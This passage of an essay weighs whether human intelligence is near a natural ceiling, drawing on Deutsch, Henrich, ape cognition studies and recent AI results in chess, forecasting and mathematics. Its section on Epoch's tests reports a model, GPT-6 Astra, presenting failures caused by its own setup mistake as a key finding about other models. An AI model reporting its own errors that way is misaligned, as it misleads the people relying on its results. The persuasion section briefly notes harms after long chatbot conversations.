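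The disagreement is mostly about how much each edit would do. The critic thought superhuman intelligence might eventually be possible, and the essay advised against going much beyond the natural human range in the first generation. Neither side treats the average person as the best human biology can produce, and the existence of much abler people with the same basic brain rules that out. Nobody has such evidence about people abler than any who have lived. Raising intelligence a few standard deviations beyond that point might require only removing harmful mutations, or it might cause side effects that no study of living people could have revealed.

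## Whether humans crossed a last threshold: general thought and shared culture

Someone much more intelligent than any living person might still not have as large an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees, which still live by foraging while we have landed on the Moon. If our ancestors gained that advantage by crossing a threshold, nobody can gain a similar one by crossing the same threshold again. One candidate for the threshold is general thought, the ability to think about any subject. Another is cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because people learn from others and add to it.

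### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) contains a similar idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem", which Yudkowsky discusses. In Egan's future, human-level minds run on fast computers but none are superintelligent, because any human-level mind can already think about anything thinkable.

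Both ideas rest on an analogy with computers. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch recalls that the circuits in a washing machine could once only run a washing machine. Manufacturers now use a cheap general-purpose chip, which could run any program if it had enough time and memory. A faster computer gets answers sooner, but a slow one with enough memory can compute all the same things. Even a system as simple as the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, can imitate any computer. If minds are like this, all minds above some threshold have the same reach, and Deutsch thinks humans are above it.

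*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, he argues, then the world is not explicable. He compares believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain to believing in the Greek gods.

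This leaves out explanations or solutions that exist but are too unwieldy for a brain. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of the Rubik's cube. No position needs more than 20 moves to solve, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that computers store them in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using memorized sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. The 20-move solutions aren't supernatural, and Deutsch could fairly say that we just lack the memory for them, but memory makes a very large difference to what a mind can do.

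### Why simulating a genius is not understanding

Yudkowsky objects that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. With endless paper and patience, one of them could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

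It would also take an extremely long time. Suppose each of the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses (Cannell's figure) passes one signal a second, and the person can work out one signal a second. One second of von Neumann's thought would then take about 6 million years to work out, and a one-hour lecture would take longer than the universe has existed.

Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would be universal in this sense too, as most complex systems are. A threshold that mice have crossed can't explain why humans went to the Moon. One reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly argues that a kindergartner could learn to carry out every logical operation in a computer chip, but would have no idea what the operations were for and could not work them out again after forgetting them.

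Another reader replied that Deutsch treats the ability to explain as a separate threshold from the ability to compute, one that people have crossed and ordinary computers have not. This answers the objection about the mouse, but it also removes much of the support that the analogy with computers gave his claim. Alan Turing could prove that one machine can imitate all the others because he had an exact definition of a computing machine. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so the claim that humans can understand every explanation is a conjecture.

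There may still be a threshold between apes and humans. A person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can work out that the centre is a good square before playing a game. Other animals seem to learn mostly by trying things or watching others. Yudkowsky accepts that we can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number 37. But he thinks there is a much higher threshold ahead of us, beyond which a mind could quickly give itself the right concepts for almost any solvable problem. Some people can't learn linear algebra, which is evidence that we have not reached it.

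In a national literacy survey, between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they learned enough of the culture that physics belongs to. He thinks a difficulty that common must come from the brain's software, meaning the ideas and motives a person has acquired, rather than its hardware. He gives the example of someone who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want to enough to do the work.

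Twin studies are evidence against this explanation. Patel points out that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share, but nobody has identified one. When Walker asked whether inherited differences limit people as universal explainers, Deutsch answered, "It would if it was true." The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that the evidence from twins and adopted children is too strong to dismiss.

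Deutsch could accept this evidence and still hold that human minds are universal. Genes might make one brain faster than another, or give it more working memory, while both could eventually understand everything. But then two universal minds could differ as much as a struggling reader and a quantum physicist do, and universality would not limit how far a machine could surpass the physicist.

In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must also have been able to create explanations, because they could not have made their technology otherwise. If so, our ancestors crossed the threshold to general thought when their brains averaged less than 1,000 ml. Brains then grew by about half before the end of the last ice age, even though larger brains use more energy. That growth would be hard to explain if greater intelligence brought little benefit past the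 threshold.

### Adding speed and memory from outside

Deutsch's best answer to the pencil example is that people can extend their own minds. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. If a machine has a special part for mathematical insight, that part is only more circuitry, and an artificial copy could exchange signals with our neurons as other parts of the brain do. The reader who gave the kindergarten example accepts at least that if engineers added the new hardware slowly and joined it seamlessly to the brain, the person's later self could come to understand anything.

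This may be right, but it means that the present human level is not a ceiling. On this view, a brain without additions is still slower and holds less than other minds could, so there are problems it will never solve in a lifetime. The additions also don't exist yet, and a machine that had them first would be ahead of us until we caught up. If someone connected a brain to hardware with 1,000 times its capacity, 99.9% of the resulting mind's capacity would be artificial. That mind might deserve to be called human, but it would be far more capable than we are.

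Deutsch's claim is hard to refute by observation. If a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that the best physicists could not follow after years of study, Deutsch could say that they needed more time or memory. He does accept a test of whether a machine can explain things at all. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model would pass if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. By Deutsch's account, such a model would have the same reach as humans even if it did a century of physics in a week.

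Even for a species capable of general thought, greater intelligence would add little only if human concepts were enough to exploit everything useful in nature and finding those uses faster did not matter much. Yudkowsky grants that every future technology we can imagine seems to need only concepts that people can grasp. This is weak evidence that human concepts are enough, because we could not imagine a technology that required concepts beyond our grasp.

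### What toddlers and apes can do

Yudkowsky thinks the argument from culture is much stronger. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe most of their abilities to what they learn from others, including language and numbers. He thinks that without this learning, a person would not be much more intelligent than other apes.

Henrich also has an explanation for why other species never began to build up shared knowledge. A large brain is worth the energy it uses only if there is a lot to learn, but there is a lot to learn only if others already have large brains and have built up some knowledge. Our ancestors may have overcome this problem because they lived on the ground, in larger groups, with their hands free for tools. From then on, as knowledge grew, selection favoured better learners, who added more of it.

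If Henrich is right, young children should be about as good as apes at solving physical problems but better at learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007) with 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but had not yet learned to read. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden food, comparing amounts and working out causes. In one social task, an experimenter showed the children and apes how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to the press release *Higher social skills are distinctly human,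 toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

The children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes.

That conclusion is too strong, because many of the chimpanzees were nearly or fully grown and the children were toddlers. Human adults would do far better on both kinds of task, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of their improvement comes from a maturing brain and how much from what other people taught them.

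The physical tests may also be too crude. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish ravens from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

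Critics have also challenged the social scores. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists differences in age, sampling, preparation and testing conditions in studies that compare apes with children. The apes in those studies were in cages and the children were not. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* reports that dogs were worse at using human cues to find food when a barrier was in the way. Children aged 18 and 36 months still succeeded from behind a barrier, but they found the task so easy that it could not have revealed a small effect.

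Sanctuary apes are often orphans, which may also have affected their scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* reports no difference on social tasks between 14 orphans and 14 mother-raised apes, so losing a mother probably doesn't explain the low social scores. But orphans did worse on physical tasks, with 12 apes in each group, so healthier chimpanzees might have beaten the toddlers on those tasks. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* argues more generally that nobody should treat results from deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

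Even if the social gap is real, it may come from having a larger brain. In *Reading wild minds*, seven primate species played simple competitive games against people. Species with larger brains were better at reasoning about their opponents, while the size of their social groups made no difference. If a larger brain also makes an animal better at learning from others, then culture is partly a result of intelligence, not a competing explanation for the leap.

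*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses another possible cause, proposed by Kliesch. Human infants can't move around much in their first year, so they learn by watching their caregivers, while young chimpanzees can explore alone. If so, some of our advantage comes from how we spend our infancy, and a machine could not repeat the gain simply by having a larger brain.

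### Whether culture is a one-time gain

Yudkowsky sets out this dispute as a series of replies, starting from the fact that there are many more humans than chimpanzees and that we communicate much better. The more of our success comes from numbers and communication, the less comes from better brains. He compares this to an investor who knows only that a portfolio of shares and bonds returned 20%, so the better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done.

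The natural reply is that human success needed both general thought and shared culture. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. People have partly tested this by raising chimpanzees at home and teaching them symbols. None has learned anything like algebra, so culture is not enough without the right brain. The opposite test, raising a child without any culture, would be monstrous.

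Those who credit culture can answer that no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use either. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across populations and centuries. A species can gain this ability only once, so better brains might never bring another leap of that size.

But we may have only just crossed the threshold. People can't copy a skill from one head to another or duplicate an Einstein. Thousands of Einsteins who could read each other's minds might be as far ahead of us in sharing knowledge as we are ahead of chimpanzees. If so, past improvements in communication should have brought large gains. Yudkowsky points to the printing press and the Industrial Revolution that followed, which seem to have brought more than speech or writing did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries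 after Gutenberg, and China had printed books long before Europe without industrializing first.

The counter-reply is that the first small step may bring most of the benefit. Suppose *N* people each do one unit of thinking, and a share *c* of everyone else's work reaches each of them. Each person then has the benefit of

1 + *c* × (*N* − 1)

units. In a population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies this benefit by a million, while going from 1% to perfect sharing multiplies it by only another 100. Yudkowsky's own example fits this formula. A thousand people who share 1% of their work outdo 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything do not outdo 100 million who share 1%.

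The result is very different for knowledge that people hand down. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. After many generations, the stock settles at 1/(1 − *r*) units.

| Share of knowledge passed on | Benefit to each of 100 million people who share with each other | Stock of knowledge after many generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
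| 1% | 1 million | 1.01 |
| 50% | 50 million | 2 |
| 99% | 99 million | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 million | 1,000 |

Cumulative culture depends on people sharing knowledge with each other and handing it down. Most of the benefit of sharing comes from the first improvements, but handing knowledge down more reliably helps most when little is already being lost. A society that cut its losses from 1% to 0.1% per generation would eventually know ten times as much. To decide whether humans have already had most of the benefit of cumulative culture, we would have to measure how much knowledge a society loses when people die and how much faster it makes discoveries when people share more. Books preserve facts well, but much skill and judgement is still lost when people die.

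Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that a species as young as ours is 99% of the way over them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He thinks it even less likely that no large thresholds remain, since people can't expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own minds. He also admits that historical growth is weak evidence for or against claims about one-time gains.

The doubt is reasonable, but the argument from culture still weakens the case for machines far more intelligent than us. If shared knowledge accounts for most of the leap from chimpanzee to human, then the leap is poor evidence that a better brain would produce another. The leap isn't evidence of a ceiling either, because it leaves open what a better brain could do.

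### Machines that copy what they learn

Griffiths argues that much of human intelligence is a way of coping with limits that machines need not share. A person has less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime and can't transfer any of it directly to another brain. Teaching, language and cumulative culture partly make up for this. A machine can copy what it has learned directly to another machine, so it depends less on them. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, a thousand people need 10 million hours in total to learn it, but one machine can practice for 10,000 hours and then be copied a thousand times.

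Machines can also start with our culture. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from text containing over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths estimates that a person speaking without a break would take more than 5,000 years to say that much aloud.

If culture was the threshold, copying would take machines further past it than we are. Under the sharing formula, a million machines that share everything would each get a benefit of one million, the same as each of 100 million people who share 1%. A thousand such machines would each get only 1,000, but making copies is much quicker than raising children. Machines could also avoid losing knowledge between generations, which produces the largest gains in the formula for handing it down. If general thought was the threshold, copying would not widen the machines' range of thought, though they could still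 do far more work within it.

Deutsch rejects the idea of a billion valuable copies because, he told Sana Labs, people are valuable for being all different. Identical copies would tend to have the same blind spots, and a thousand of them might fail at a problem for the same reason. But copies that worked on different problems would soon learn different things, which they could then share. We could test how much this helps by comparing teams of copies that share their results with teams of the same size that don't. If the advantage of sharing stopped growing once teams had more than a few copies, better sharing would probably not bring another leap.

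### Comparing AI with humanity as a whole

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that AI should be compared with collective human intelligence. No scientist works alone, and groups that communicate well can outperform their most capable members. They say that AI systems process information in isolation rather than cooperating, so talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is "more hype than insight".

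They are right that a machine can beat individuals at exams without being able to replace a scientific community. But this only sets a higher standard for AI, and there is no reason to think AI could never reach it. The claim about isolation is also out of date, since developers now run AI agents in large teams that divide up work. And AI isn't competing only with isolated people. As Griffiths points out, a human Go player can draw on what earlier generations learned, and AI beat the best players anyway. AI has since solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had collectively failed to solve.

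Large groups also combine their members' abilities rather badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team that more than 50,000 people joined at some point. Four young chess stars suggested moves, a fifth master gave advice, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far better than its best members could have alone, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would expect. But Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves.

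Majority voting is a poor way to choose chess moves, and a better-organized team might have won. Kasparov had also studied centuries of other people's games, so he too was drawing on other people's discoveries. Still, the game suggests that an AI would not need the combined brainpower of eight billion people to match what they achieve together. A more direct test would be whether a group of AI systems could keep advancing a science for years without human help.

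## How much room there is above human performance

Nothing in human anatomy, fossils or genes puts a ceiling on intelligence at the human level, but that doesn't tell us how much room there is above it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that any thinking machine has to obey physical limits, such as the speed of light. He added that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its own complexity, much as brain size in primates seems to limit how many stable relationships they can maintain. Walsh saw no reason to suppose either that people are at or near such a limit or that it is far above them. He still expected machines to overtake human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that they would then repeatedly redesign themselves and improve exponentially.

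Some limits come from mathematics. Suppose a program looks for the shortest route through 20 towns by checking every possible order. Adding two towns multiplies the work by 21 × 22, or 462, and adding three multiplies it by more than 10,000. A computer 1,000 times as fast could therefore handle only two more towns in the same time. Walsh grants that rules of thumb often find good answers without checking everything, though they work poorly on some problems. But limits like these apply to every mind, so they don't show how close people already are to them.

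### The case from the brain's constraints

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that there is room above human performance. Human brains have constraints, such as size, energy supply and signal speed, that machines need not share. If human ability is only what evolution achieved under those constraints, a system without them could plausibly go well beyond it.

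Removing a constraint can't lower the best result possible in principle, because every design allowed before is still allowed. How much it raises the best result depends on the cognitive return. A data centre running on 20 million watts has a million times the power supply of a brain, which is six tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added 1 SD of ability, the machine would be 6 SD above a typical person, about where Hsu places John von Neumann. But if the first added 1 SD and each later one added half as much as the one before, the machine would gain just under 2 SD, and no amount of power would take it past 2. In a similar example from Walsh, an AI whose improvements halve each time never gets beyond double its original intelligence.

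Speed raises the same difficulty. Walsh, adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, points out that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Speed probably helps more when a mind can already reason, since a physicist with a thousand years to work on a problem should get further than one with a year. So Carlsmith's argument makes it likely that there is some room above human performance, but it doesn't show how much. Tasks in which machines have already matched the best people provide better evidence, because we can see whether the machines kept improving.

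### Errors that nobody can avoid

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI might stop at human performance on many tasks. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. But they think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people get it mostly from knowledge and tools. Since AI is another such tool, they think an AI should be compared with a person who also has AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent than that person.

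Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important human limitation is speed. Machines are far ahead in chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and a person who teams up with a chess program can do little better than accept its moves. Few real tasks depend on speed in this way. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit this sets.

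A common way of scoring forecasts shows how this could work. The forecaster gives a probability *f*, and the score is the squared difference between *f* and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is irreducible error, and only the second is error the forecaster could avoid. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 60%. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.21, which is less than 5% better.

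However, the true chance depends on what the forecaster knows. If a forecaster gives one candidate in each of a hundred elections a 50% chance, and half of those candidates win, the forecaster scores 0.25 and appears to have reached the limit. If someone else notices a pattern and correctly sorts the same candidates into fifty with an 80% chance and fifty with a 20% chance, that person scores 0.16. Both forecasters are well calibrated, which means that events they call 50% or 80% likely happen that often. The second has better resolution, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock regards calibration and resolution as the two foundations of good forecasting. A forecaster can check calibration against past results, but has no similar way to find out how much more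 resolution is possible.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor's view leads them to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

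The forecasting prediction still held in late 2026, though by a smaller margin than when it was made. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published that spring, reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found language models to be better forecasters than the median member of the public. The models were still about 20% behind superforecasters, the small group of unusually accurate people whom Tetlock identified, but on a straight-line projection they would catch up by mid-2027.

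Even a tie with the superforecasters would not refute the prediction, though the reply presents these figures as a sign that it is failing. If models reached that level and stayed there for years, that would be good evidence of a task plateau. We can't use a straight line to predict whether that will happen, because it assumes there is no plateau.

Models may also have lagged for a reason unrelated to human skill. The review *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the field unfriendly to algorithms, because its data are hard to put into numbers and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. Older programs could not read a diplomatic statement, but language models can. Human success against those older programs is therefore weak evidence of how close people are to the limit.

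Nobody has properly tested the prediction about persuasion. The reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to earlier tests, in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, something people often do willingly. The reply also lists suicides and an assassination attempt that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases matter a great deal for safety, but they don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator, because human manipulators have driven people to the same acts.

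People could also disagree about what would prove either prediction wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. If an AI persuaded more people than humans do only because it never got tired of talking to them, a defender of the prediction could attribute the difference to patience. The AI's victims would still be harmed just as much.

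### Games and hurricanes

Chess shows how much room there can be above the best human at one task. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program was rated about 3,560 in July 2020, some 680 points above Magnus Carlsen's record, and programs have improved since. For a gap that large, the rating formula gives Carlsen an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(680/400)) ≈ 0.02

or two points from a hundred games, which could be four draws and 96 losses. The gap is nearly as large as the one between a beginner and a strong club player.

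Much of this advantage comes from speed and volume, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A chess program examines vastly more positions than a person can, and most modern ones judge them with neural networks trained on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. But people also no longer improve the program's play. *AI is not normal technology* notes that Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a program together would beat the strongest program alone, although by about 2013 the person was adding nothing. The pair's results since then are therefore not evidence of what the person can do.

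The same essay gives an example that doesn't depend on quick thinking. Predictions of protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, which could easily have been mistaken for the limit, until AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, reached about 90%. But people didn't evolve to work out protein shapes and are bad at it without computers, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence of how much room there is above human performance in tasks that people do well.

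Hurricane forecasting is a better test of the plateau claim because it involves real chance and trained experts with good tools. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use many computer models, including AI models since June 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares their official forecasts with Google DeepMind's model. In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate in predicting storms' strength.

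At least some of the error in the official forecasts of storms' paths was therefore avoidable. If an official five-day forecast missed by 300 km, a 30% improvement would reduce the miss to 210 km. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The centre ranks the model among its best tools, so its forecasters had AI help. This makes it the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, between AI alone and people using AI, and the AI alone predicted storms' paths better.

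The sample is small, though, and covers only the first part of one season. Official forecasters also have aims besides accuracy, such as avoiding sudden changes between forecasts that would confuse people deciding whether to evacuate. And the result doesn't show that the model understands storms better in the way a better scientist would. Its advantage probably comes from having learned from far more past weather than a forecaster could study. No person can simulate the atmosphere in their head, so weather forecasting is another task that people were never good at without machines.

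### Mathematics

People have worked on mathematics for thousands of years, including some of the most able. A proof is either right or wrong, so chance plays no part in it. If human mathematicians were close to a plateau, AI should also have failed to solve the famous open problems, unless those problems needed only more labour.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

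The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move every point of a space to a new position. It holds, roughly, that if such a map changes all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial map exactly undoes it. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped find a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Anyone could have checked it decades ago if somebody had thought of it, so this is the best evidence of the three for better thinking, or at least a better sense of where to look.

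The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers confirmed it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic.

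Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try this in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For instance, it suggested repeating one step of the argument more times as the primes involved get larger, which he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

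The proof also took an enormous amount of work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Someone writing 100 lines every working day would need about 680 years to write as much. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

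So the proof involved both new ideas and superhuman volume, and we can't yet say how much each mattered. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to shorten it massively. If they get it down to a few hundred pages, people could have written it but lacked the ideas. If it stays at hundreds of thousands of pages, no person could have finished it, however good their ideas were.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the Riemann proof as the work of a person with a powerful tool, but that description fits other results less well. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, so the person contributed very little to them.

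There is also a selection effect, because companies announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail at. AI might just be solving the famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, accepts that this was a reasonable doubt about the earlier results, but argues that it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch more often than any other. This is a good reply to the doubt about individual problems, but mathematics as a whole may still suit AI unusually well.

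### Ordinary work

In the same month as the Riemann proof, the best models were still failing at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it would apply to an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

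*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the work over. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra let the models it was testing write too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup mistake had caused them. A careful research assistant would probably have noticed the mistake. Running GPT-6 Astra faster would not have prevented it.

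No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, models will always fail most of those that remain. The failures are still real, and they fit other reports. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest models often work at the level of human experts but still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

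The gap is similar in paid freelance work, though it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share they rate at least as good. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best system's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

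These results show that machines are below people on many tasks, but not that people are near a limit. If people were near one, the best systems would catch up with good employees and then stop improving, and on most of these tasks they haven't caught up yet. Neither test could detect much room above the human level, because the Remote Labor Index scores a design slightly better than the professional's the same as one ten times better, and Epoch's scale ends at what Epoch expects of an employee.

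### Tasks with slow feedback

Chess programs, weather models and theorem provers all get clear feedback quickly. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. The reasoning is that a developer can let a model make a huge number of attempts and train it on the ones that succeed.

A clear test may not be enough, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a new technique for training AI. They compared the results with a human-made technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. How well a technique works is easy to measure, yet the models' best efforts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. One reason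 may be that trying out a training technique means training a model, while checking a step in a proof takes almost no time. The comparison is also a hard one, because the human technique had already been shown to work. Most human ideas for new techniques fail too, and their inventors seldom publish them.

Forecasting elections is harder to learn than either, because nobody can run more of them. It takes many questions even to find out which of two forecasters is better. If their average scores differ by *d* and the difference varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of *v*, they need to answer roughly

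(2 × *v* / *d*)²

independent questions before the gap stands out from luck. With *d* = 0.01 and *v* = 0.1, that is 400 questions. A tournament with hundreds of short-term questions can provide that many within a year or so. A government that wants to know which adviser is better at predicting the effects of pension reforms over twenty years will never have 400 cases.

The hurricane results apply only partly to such tasks. The weather follows the same physics every year, so a model can learn from decades of records and be tested on the next storm. Politics changes as parties, laws and voters change, and old elections are poor practice for a language model that has already read the results. Persuasion is closer to the checkable tasks, since a salesman or a swindler finds out within minutes or days whether an attempt has worked. A company could train a model on millions of such conversations.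 Success in chess and mathematics therefore gives more reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion than their prediction about geopolitics.

The Riemann proof shows that forecasting is also limited by access to private information. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Claude did no better when asked about the next 40 days, giving a probability of 0.05%. These errors came mainly from missing information rather than chance. By Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude had finished the proof on November 16, four days before he released it, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known. A more intelligent forecaster might have guessed a little better from public signs, but access to the right people would have helped far more.

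Skills that a model learns from checkable problems might help with problems whose answers are hard to check. Someone who reasons well about proofs can often spot a bad argument about pensions. So far the transfer looks weak, since models that do outstanding mathematics are still poor judges of their own research. But slow feedback limits people too. An official who sees the results of three or four major policies in a career has little chance to learn from them, so we have no reason to think such officials are near the limit of what is possible. Machines may be able to do much better than people at these tasks, but they would have few quick ways to learn how.
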